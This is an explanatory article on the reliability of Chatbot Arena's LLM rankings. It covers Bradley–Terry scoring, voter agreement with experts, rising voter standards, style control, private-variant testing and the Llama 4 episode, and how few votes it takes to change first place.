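Arena's *FAQ* explains that the scores come from a Bradley–Terry model, which combines each model's results against all its opponents. The usual scale is the one for chess ratings, where a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one:

expected win rate = 1 / (1 + 10^(−lead/400))

| Lead in points | Expected win rate | Example from the November 2026 leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
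| 7 | 51% | Gemini 4 Carbon (1st) over Gemini 4 Argon (2nd) |
| 34 | 55% | Gemini 4 Carbon over Muse Spark 1.2 (15th) |
| 100 | 64% | |
| 222 | 78% | Gemini 4 Carbon over Granite 4.1 8B, a small, cheap model |
| 400 | 91% | |

These rates count a tie as half a win. Only the differences between scores are meaningful, so Gemini 4 Carbon's score of 1,527 doesn't show how good its answers are.

Each score also has a margin of error. In another snapshot of the text ranking, the top model had 4,273 votes and a margin of 10 points either way, while a model with 84,375 votes had a margin of 3 points. Arena uses these margins to calculate a "rank spread", the best and worst rank a model could plausibly have. A model's best rank is one more than the number of models whose whole range of plausible scores lies above its own. The top model's rank spread in that snapshot was 1 to 3.

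### Hidden names

Voters who don't know which models they are comparing can't easily favour a famous company. Users can also compare two models they pick by name, but those votes don't affect the leaderboard. Chiang and colleagues also removed conversations that mentioned names such as "GPT" or "Anthropic". A regular user may still recognise a model by its style.

These precautions don't show how much a company's reputation would affect the votes if the names were visible. Comparing blind votes with votes on named models would give some idea, though users who choose the models themselves probably write different prompts.

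A familiar company can still have an advantage when the models' names are hidden. Since March 2026, Arena has turned 10% of its ordinary chats with a single model into comparisons between two random models. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), a model had an advantage in these votes if it came from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier answers. Users may have become used to that company's style, or its models may simply be better at continuing each other's conversations.

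These voters also favoured the answer on the left, which is direct evidence that position bias affects people as well as model judges. Arena added a term for each bias to the Bradley–Terry model, but the changelog doesn't include the size of either bias.

### Fresh prompts from real users

Because users write their own prompts, developers can't train a model on the exact questions in advance, as they can with a fixed test. The prompts are also varied. When Chiang and colleagues used software to sort them into 600 topics, the largest made up only 1% of the total. About 77% of the conversations were in English.

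Some topics separate models much better than others. Chiang and colleagues compared GPT-4 with Llama 2 70B on 30 prompts from each of several topics, using GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. GPT-4's win rate was 96.7% for programming games in Python but 53.3% for film recommendations. A model's overall score therefore depends partly on what users ask. Arena now publishes separate rankings for several fields, including law and medicine.

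Voters write their own prompts, so they know what they wanted, which a paid annotator would have to guess. But people often ask a question because they don't know the answer, so they may miss a factual error that an expert would notice.

### Many voters and missing pairs

By January 2024, about 90,000 users had cast 240,000 votes, fewer than three each on average. With so many voters, individual quirks and careless mistakes largely average out, though shared preferences, such as a liking for long answers, do not. Establishing a lead as small as 7 points directly would still take almost 20,000 decisive votes between the two models.

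Some volunteers don't take the task seriously. Chiang and colleagues tested a filter that compares a user's votes with earlier votes on the same pairs of models. They tried it on 25 ordinary users and 25 who had entered repetitive or meaningless prompts. At the stricter of two settings, it flagged 13 of the 25 who had entered such prompts and one ordinary user. Since September 2025, Arena has removed votes from users with anomalous voting patterns.

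The 427 models on the text leaderboard form 90,951 pairs. If the votes were spread evenly, each pair would have about 100, far too few to measure a small difference. The Bradley–Terry model can also use votes against shared opponents to estimate the difference between two models, even if they were never compared directly. These estimates are less accurate for the closely related models that Bakshi and colleagues studied.

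Arena can also choose which models to compare. Chiang and colleagues simulated a rule that favours pairs where another vote would most reduce uncertainty. Random pairing needed 54% more votes than this rule to estimate the win rates between individual pairs equally precisely, but only 5% more to estimate the models' scores. The gain is smaller for scores probably because each score combines votes from many pairs. When calculating the scores, Chiang and colleagues gave more weight to votes on rarely shown pairs so that a model's score wouldn't depend on which models it was compared with most often.

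### Do voters agree with experts?

Chiang and colleagues checked the votes by having two experts, both graduate students at Berkeley, judge a random sample of 160 comparisons of GPT-4-Turbo with Llama 2 13B or GPT-3.5-Turbo. The experts didn't know which model had written which answer, and they spent 3–5 minutes on each comparison, checking facts with tools such as a search engine.

| | GPT-4-Turbo against Llama 2 13B | GPT-4-Turbo against GPT-3.5-Turbo |
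|---|---|---|
| Agreement, users and expert 1 | 72.8% | 73.8% |
| Agreement, users and expert 2 | 77.8% | 83.1% |
| Agreement, expert 1 and expert 2 | 89.8% | 79.4% |
| GPT-4-Turbo's win rate, users | 81.2% | 76.3% |
| GPT-4-Turbo's win rate, expert 1 | 89.4% | 82.5% |
| GPT-4-Turbo's win rate, expert 2 | 86.9% | 89.4% |

Chiang and colleagues conclude that the votes are of decent quality. They attribute most of the gap between users and experts to users making mistakes or overlooking factual errors.

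The agreement rates overstate how well users' judgments matched the experts', because GPT-4-Turbo was so much stronger than its opponents. A voter who ignored the answers and picked GPT-4-Turbo over Llama at random 81.2% of the time would agree with expert 1 in about 75% of comparisons, slightly more often than the real users did. With ties excluded, the kappas between users and experts range from about −0.07 to 0.42. The kappas between the two experts are about 0.51 for the Llama comparisons and 0.16 for the others, so the experts weren't a very reliable standard.

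Individual votes on a leaderboard can be wrong as long as the errors average out. Users and experts all preferred GPT-4-Turbo to Llama by a wide margin, which is more reassuring than the agreement on individual comparisons. But GPT-4-Turbo's lead was about 250 points in the users' votes and 330 to 370 points in the experts' verdicts. Random mistakes by users would shrink the lead, because they pull win rates towards 50%.

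The sample also doesn't show whether users can rank closely matched models correctly, and the leading models are now only a few points apart. The Expert ranking that Arena introduced in November 2025 doesn't resolve this, because it uses the most demanding 5.5% of prompts but doesn't require voters to be experts. Chiang and colleagues expected most voters to be hobbyists and researchers, so voters' preferences may also differ from those of the wider public.

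### Rising standards

Arena's four buttons let researchers compare how relative and absolute judgments change over time. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 1,260,967 blind votes from May 2023 to August 2024. It used only pairs of "frozen" models, which were either dated versions that companies offered as unchanging or models with fixed, downloadable weights. If votes on such a pair changed, the likely causes were the voters, their prompts or the way the site presented and ran the models.

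The share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17.1% over the whole period, and within the same pair of models it rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Fourteen pairs had at least 50 votes both in May–October 2023 and in February–August 2024. The share rose in all fourteen, and when Chen and colleagues combined them, it rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. The share of ties hardly changed, so the extra "both are bad" votes replaced votes for one of the answers.

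Comparisons were steadier than "both are bad" votes. Over seven months of 2024, the stronger model's share of decisive votes had a trend of 0.00 points a month, while the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.91 points a month. The margin of error allows for a change of about two points either way in the stronger model's share over the whole period.

The good evidence that comparisons stayed stable comes from 2024. In 2023, the stronger model's share fell to 9.4 points below its May level, then settled 4 to 6 points below it from December on. Only 8% of the votes date from 2023, and the early ones cover few models, so the fall may be partly noise.

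The site's overall figures show that an absolute measure can hide improvement in the models. A typical model from August 2024 should win about 78% of comparisons with one from May 2023. Yet the share of comparisons in which voters called both answers bad was slightly higher in August 2024 (20.6%) than in May 2023 (19.4%).

### Did the voters change?

The share of "both are bad" votes could have risen because newer voters were stricter, even if no one had changed their mind. Chen and colleagues therefore compared the earlier and later votes of each of 24,508 people who had used the site over at least a month. Among these voters, the share still rose by 1.90 points a month.

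Between verdicts that the same voter gave on the same pair more than a month apart, the rise was 2.30 points a month. That estimate uses only 11,642 votes and has a margin of error of about 1.3 points, but it is clearly above zero.

Newcomers also became stricter. With each passing month, a newcomer's first recorded vote on the same pair was 1.25 percentage points more likely to be "both are bad". Experience with Arena can't explain this, since these voters had no earlier recorded votes there. They may have got used to better models elsewhere. Seeing a strong model in one comparison didn't make voters harsher in the next, so any adjustment is probably gradual.

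Chen and colleagues also tested explanations that don't involve the voters' standards:

- Adjusting for the language, content and difficulty of the prompts reduced the rise only slightly, to 1.63 points a month. On easy English prompts with a single question, it was 1.30.
- For models whose answers stayed about the same length, which suggests that the site hadn't changed how it ran them, the rise was 1.16.
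- Within the periods between changes to the voting page, it was 1.03.

Given the smaller figures, prompts and technical changes could explain part of the rise, but probably not all of it. Nor was the rise due only to a few very active voters. The most active 1% cast 22% of the votes, but the rise was still 1.65 without them.

Chen and colleagues identified voters by network address, so two people in one office could count as one voter, and one person could count as two. Users may have asked harder questions in ways that the difficulty labels missed, which can't be checked because the records don't include the text of the prompts. The models improved almost steadily over time, so their effect can't be separated from that of anything else that grew over the same months. The votes also can't show whether people expected more from an answer or noticed more of its faults. The data end in August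 2024, and standards may have risen at a different rate since then.

### Using frozen models as a reference

If voters' standards rise by about the same amount for every model, researchers can measure the effect on models that haven't changed and subtract it. Suppose that between January and June, the share of "both are bad" votes rises from 15% to 20% for pairs of unchanged models, and from 12% to 18% for comparisons involving a company's chatbot. Five points of the chatbot's six-point increase probably reflect stricter voters, and only the remaining point suggests that the chatbot got worse.

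Chen and colleagues tested this correction on 18 frozen models with at least 10,000 votes each. For each model, they estimated the monthly change from pairs that didn't include it, then subtracted that change from the verdicts on its own pairs. Before the correction, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.40 points a month on average, and 17 of the 18 models appeared to be getting significantly worse. The correction reduced the average rise to 0.19 points a month. Three models still had a significant rise and one had a significant fall, so the method works well on average but can be wrong about a particular model.

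Frozen models still receive new prompts each month. Showing voters a fixed set of prompts and answers would be a stricter test, because any change in the verdicts would then have to come from the voters or the website. Researchers should also keep the uncorrected figure, because a company measuring how satisfied its users are today needs to know that they now reject answers they would once have accepted.

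Voters' rising standards can also affect relative scores. In their own ratings, Chen and colleagues counted each "both are bad" vote as half a win for each model. Suppose the stronger model wins two thirds of decisive votes and 19% of all votes are ordinary ties. If "both are bad" votes rise from 15.5% to 23.3% of the total, the stronger model's lead shrinks from 77 points to 68, even though voters who choose a winner favour it as often as before.

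Scores based only on decisive votes avoid this problem. Arena also publishes a ranking that excludes ties. In one snapshot, this ranking used about a quarter fewer votes, and the gap between the first and sixth models was 28 points instead of 23. Tang and colleagues found that ties often reveal more about the prompt than about the models, which is another reason to look at both rankings.

Since May 2026, Arena's rankings have included votes from ordinary chats that it turns into comparisons. Users can pick A or B or skip the question, and Arena ignores the skips. The additional votes make the scores more precise, but they don't show whether the winning answer was good. Chen and colleagues suggest asking for a forced choice and, separately, whether the answers are acceptable, so that every comparison records both a relative and an absolute judgment.

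## Where do Chatbot Arena rankings lose reliability?

Bad votes in Chatbot Arena, such as a vote for the bridge summary with the wrong closing date, don't always produce a bad ranking. Suppose model P wins 60% of careful votes against model Q, which gives it a 70-point lead, and a fifth of all voters click at random. P's win rate falls to 58% and its lead to 56 points, so P stays ahead. But a preference that many voters share, such as a liking for long answers, can put Q ahead.

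A ranking can be misleading even when every vote is sound. A company may test many versions of a model and publish only the highest score, or two models may be so close that a few votes decide which comes first.

### Who votes, and on what

Arena's voters are people who choose to visit the site. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) note in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a critical study of Arena, that software developers are overrepresented among its users. One released set of 33,000 conversations includes dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none that mention Chaucer. At the time, prompts were limited to 12,000 characters, which ruled out many long documents.

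The leaderboard's margins of error show only how much a score might change if the same sort of people voted again on the same sort of prompts, so they don't cover this problem.

When two models are good at different things, the mix of prompts affects their relative ratings, even if voters' preferences on each kind of prompt stay the same. Suppose P wins 60% of comparisons with Q on coding prompts and 45% on all others. If a quarter of the prompts are about coding, P wins 48.75% overall and is 9 Elo points behind. If half are, P wins 52.5% and is 17 points ahead.

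The mix of prompts on Chatbot Arena has changed a great deal. Singh and colleagues found that the share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. Russian alone rose from 1% to 15.7% by December 2024. In May 2026, Arena began counting votes from ordinary chats, which it says have longer and harder prompts and more often involve coding.

Arena doesn't verify voters' knowledge of a subject or require them to check answers before voting. *Style Over Substance* (2025) found that judges rated answers with factual errors more favourably than answers that were too short or contained grammatical errors. Scoring accuracy and other properties separately significantly improved the evaluations of model judges, but not those of crowd workers. Perhaps the workers hadn't noticed the errors, in which case asking about accuracy separately wouldn't help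 much.

### Style control

In 2024, the small model GPT-4o-mini ranked surprisingly high on Chatbot Arena and Anthropic's Claude surprisingly low. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), by the organisation that then ran the site, suggested that writing style was a large part of the explanation. It introduced style control, which adds differences in length and formatting to the Bradley–Terry model:

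log odds that A beats B = (*s*_A − *s*_B) + β₁ × (difference in length) + β₂ × (difference in formatting)

Formatting means features such as headings, lists and bold text. The calculation estimates the β values and the models' scores together from the votes. The difference between *s*_A and *s*_B then predicts how often A would win if both answers had the same length and formatting.

Style control changed the Chatbot Arena ranking, and the shifts can be large. In earlier Arena data, a typical difference in length raised the longer answer's odds of winning by 28%, equivalent to 43 rating points. If model A leads model B by 40 points and its answers are usually longer by that amount, style control puts A 3 points behind. On the November 2026 leaderboard, only 34 points separated the first model from the fifteenth.

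But style control can't distinguish useful length from padding. If A's summaries are longer than B's because only A's include the bridge's closing date, the adjustment removes some of the credit A earned for the date. It also gives length the same weight on every prompt, although Search Arena users valued length less for simple factual questions.

Chen, Chiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, adjusted for two aspects of style beyond length and formatting, the number of emojis and the tone of the answer, from very negative to very positive. They warn that their analysis is observational, so a cheerful tone might go along with better answers instead of winning votes itself. None of these adjustments helps when a true answer and a false one look alike and the voter doesn't know which is true.

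### Llama 4 and the private variants

In April 2025, an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place on Chatbot Arena, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Many users assumed it was the model Meta had released. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* reports that they soon noticed the public version lacked the expressive, emoji-filled answers they had seen on the leaderboard.

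LMArena, as the site was then called, published more than 2,000 of the comparisons. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the model had been customised for human preference. The votes may have fairly measured the experimental model, but it was a mistake to treat its rank as that of a different model.

From January to March 2025, Singh and colleagues collected 5,864 comparisons from Chatbot Arena and prompted the anonymous models to identify who had trained them. They attributed 27 private variants to Meta in the run-up to Llama 4, 10 to Google and 7 to Amazon, and found none from academic labs. Meta had 43 including those on the separate leaderboard for images. These counts rely on the models' own answers, and the researchers couldn't trace 14 other models to a company.

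Many of the study's authors worked at Cohere or its research arm, Cohere Labs, whose models compete on the leaderboard. They disclose this and say they began the study because one of Cohere's models seemed to appear in too few comparisons. Arena also has an interest in the dispute, since its business depends on the ranking's reputation.

### What choosing the best variant does to a score

Suppose a company submits ten identical copies of a model whose true score is 1,400. If each measured score has a standard error of 10 points, the highest of the ten will be about 1,415 on average. If the company publishes only that score, its model will look about 15 points better than it is, even though every vote was honest.

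| Identical copies tested | Expected excess, standard error of 10 points | Expected excess, about 3,000 votes per copy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 10 | 15 | 10 |
| 27 | 20 | 13 |
| 50 | 22 | 14 |

The last column uses a standard error of 6.3 points, which Singh and colleagues calculate for 3,000 votes. A difference of only 10 points can move a model several places near the top of the leaderboard.

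Singh and colleagues report a much larger gain, about 100 points from choosing the best of ten variants. They simulated variants that really differ in quality, drawing the true scores from a bell curve centred on 1,200 and taking the highest. The gain depends entirely on how wide the curve is. A gain of 100 points requires a standard deviation of about 65, which means two random variants would differ by 73 points on average. That seems far too much for versions of one model that are all serious candidates for release. An appendix to the same study gives a gain of about 50 points for 20 variants, which requires a standard deviation of only 27. More variants can't produce a smaller gain from the same curve, so the two figures must rest on different assumptions.

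When variants differ in quality, the lead of the highest-scoring one is partly real and partly luck. Suppose the true scores of ten variants have a standard deviation of 20 points and each measurement has a standard error of 10. The variant with the highest measured score will appear on the leaderboard, on average, 34.4 points above the variants' mean. About 27.5 of those points are real and 6.9 are luck.

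New votes gradually remove the part of the winning variant's score that came from luck. If Arena combines 3,000 votes from before the release with 3,000 from after it, this excess falls by half. If Arena discards the earlier votes, the excess disappears. The real improvement remains, but a rival with equally good variants that could test only one would score 27.5 points lower on average. The winning variant is also known to be better only at pleasing Arena's voters.

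Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of Cohere's Aya Vision 8B to Chatbot Arena. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models between them. They also submitted two different versions of Aya Vision 32B, which scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

### Unequal sampling and silent removals

A model that appears in more comparisons gets a more precise score, and its developer may get more data. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google received 19.2% of all Chatbot Arena data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, together received 29.7%. A developer that runs its own model for the site sees every prompt the model receives, while others could request only a fifth of the data involving their models.

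The most striking figures on sampling come from single days and are weaker evidence of a lasting difference than the shares of all data. On its busiest day, one OpenAI model appeared in 34% of the comparisons that the researchers collected, compared with 3.3% for the startup Reka's model. But OpenAI's figure comes from only 100 comparisons, on the day after the date in the model's name, when interest in it was probably high.

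Access to prompts is valuable partly because users repeat them. Among 197,217 prompts sent to Cohere's models between November 2024 and April 2025, about 20% were duplicates or near-duplicates. In January, users repeated 7.3% of the December prompts word for word.

Singh and colleagues tested whether training on Arena data helps by training three versions of a small model, with Arena data making up 0%, 30% or 70% of the training material. On 500 difficult prompts from Arena, the versions won 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of comparisons with Llama 3.1 8B, respectively, with a language model picking the winners. On MMLU, a general knowledge test, the version with the most Arena data did slightly worse than the version with none (65.9% against 66.5%). The extra data evidently made the model better at prompts like Arena's without making it more knowledgeable.

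Arena also stops showing older models. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in comparisons in March and April 2025, although the site's code listed only 47 as retired. This affected 80% of proprietary models, 88% of open-weight models and 89% of fully open-source models, a modest difference.

Retiring a model can distort the ranking if the mix of prompts changes afterwards. In one of Singh and colleagues' simulations, model B beats model D 90% of the time on one kind of task and 20% of the time on another. If 90% of prompts are of the first kind, B wins 83% of comparisons with D. If the proportions later reverse, B wins only 27%. But if D has retired before the change, the Bradley–Terry model has only the earlier comparisons between them, in which B won 83% of the time. In the full simulation, which had four models, retiring D halfway through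 moved two models up and two down relative to the ranking with D kept in. The win rates were invented and unusually extreme, so the simulation shows that this error can occur but doesn't measure its size on the real leaderboard.

### Arena's reply

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the 100-point gain from private testing came from an arbitrary bell curve, not from anything on the site. LMArena's own simulation gave a gain of about 11 points after testing 50 variants with 3,000 votes each, close to the 14 in the table above. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note on the original simulation, adds that the simulation confuses luck with real differences between variants, and that helping developers find their best variant is part of a benchmark's job. LMArena is right about how much luck contributes, but its argument doesn't answer the complaint about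 fairness, which is about who had the chance to choose their best variant.

Two identical copies of Aya Vision 8B scored 17 points apart. LMArena pointed out that the scores had margins of error of roughly 20 to 27 points, which Singh and colleagues had left out. The gap was therefore ordinary noise, which is a good reason not to treat the two ranks as different. But a company benefits from this same noise when it publishes only the higher score.

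LMArena denied favouring large companies. It said that its policy, public since March 2024, let any developer submit as many variants as the site had room for, and that it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in 2025, two to three times as many as xAI or OpenAI. However, it promised to state explicitly in a future version of the policy that everyone may test several variants, which suggests that the existing version hadn't made this clear.

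The organisers also disputed two smaller points and clarified a third:

- They put the share of open models at 40.9%, not 8.8%, because the lower figure left out open-weight models such as Llama. The revised version of the study counts the two groups separately, and its shares add up to 38.6%.
- They objected to the claim that Arena data can improve performance by 112%, the relative increase from 23.5% to 49.9%, because no human had voted in that experiment.
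- They confirmed that they show the best models more often, but said that they do this to give users a better experience, whichever company made the model.

### What changed afterwards

Arena has since adopted several of the proposed reforms. Its April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, lets all developers test multiple variants, within the system's limits. If voters have compared a model before its release, its score stays "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive. Arena publishes a list of retired models. It also reweights votes to account for unequal sampling, although this doesn't change who receives the most data.

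After the Llama 4 episode, Arena also tightened its rules on matching versions. A developer that wants a score before the public release must confirm in writing that it will release the tested model. If the public version differs, Arena removes the model until it can evaluate that version.

Singh and colleagues also asked Arena to publish the scores of all private variants and to limit how many a developer could test at once, for example to three. The policy does neither. Developers still receive the results of anonymous tests privately and can withdraw a variant before its test is over. The preliminary label deals with most of the luck in a score chosen from several variants, but readers can't see how many variants a company tried.

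### When two votes decide first place

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) found in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* that removing two votes from one set of Chatbot Arena data was enough to change the leading model. They estimated how much each vote affected the gap between two models, removed the votes that did most to keep the models in their current order, and recalculated the scores.

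| Data | Who judged | Votes or games removed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Users | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Chatbot Arena | A language model | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Search Arena | Users | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench | Experts | 92 of 3,355 | 2.74% |
| MT-bench | A language model | 40 of 2,400 | 1.67% |
| NBA basketball | None (game results) | 17 of 109,892 | 0.015% |

The two votes separated two versions of GPT-4. In each vote, one of these versions had lost to a much weaker model, ranked 43rd or 45th. Such upsets aren't necessarily mistakes, because a model that wins 90% of its comparisons with a weak rival still loses one in ten.

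The two versions must have had nearly equal scores. As a rough calculation, suppose a model has 5,000 votes and wins 75% of them. Removing one loss to an opponent it should beat 90% of the time raises its score by about 0.17 points, so removing two raises it by about a third of a point. The score's margin of error would be about 11 points either way, and confirming a lead of a third of a point directly would take more than eight million decisive votes between the two models. The data therefore couldn't establish which version was better. For such closely related models, direct votes would also be better evidence than results against weak opponents.

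Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-bench's ranking was harder to overturn because it used expert annotators and 80 carefully designed questions. The experts probably aren't the main reason, since the ranking was also fairly stable when a language model judged the answers. MT-bench also compared only six models, and its top two, GPT-4 and Claude v1, came from different companies and were probably further apart in quality than two versions of GPT-4. Testing whether experts make a ranking more stable would require experts and ordinary users to judge the same models on the same questions.

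Readers can spot near-ties by checking the leaderboard's rank spread as well as the rank. But Huang and colleagues found that rankings based on margins of error can also be fragile. In some of their datasets, one model was the sole leader until they removed a small share of the votes.

### How stable is the whole ranking?

Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, tested other kinds of changes on the same 57,477 votes, which covered 64 models. They changed the leader by removing five votes, reversing three or adding nine. Huang and colleagues did so by removing only two, so these numbers are sufficient but may not be the smallest possible.

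The overall order was much steadier. Reversing thirty votes, chosen to disrupt the order as much as possible, changed the order of only about 15 of the 2,016 pairs of models. Removing thirty votes changed about 6, and thirty random changes had almost no effect. Widespread careless voting is a greater concern than a few odd votes. Huang and colleagues cite a study in which replacing 10% of the votes with random ones moved two models by up to five places. Several studies have shown that dishonest voters could also shift a ranking deliberately.

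Oyarhoseini and colleagues then set a stricter test, in which the lower-ranked of two neighbouring models had to overtake the other so clearly that their margins of error no longer overlapped. Across seven datasets, this took 13 times as many changes on average. On the Arena data, reversing 12 votes was enough for the models in 22nd and 23rd place, which seems very few. If each model had 2,000 votes, 12 reversals would move the gap by only about 10 points, and separating the margins would take about 34 points. Either those two models had far fewer votes, or the study's approximate margins were too narrow.

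Removing a whole model affected the rankings more than changing single votes did. When Oyarhoseini and colleagues deleted the most influential model and all its votes, 6.2% of the total, 28 other models changed places, one by ten ranks. But only about 1.5% of the remaining pairs changed order, because most of the moves were between models with similar scores. Retiring a model from Arena should have a smaller effect, since its old votes still count.
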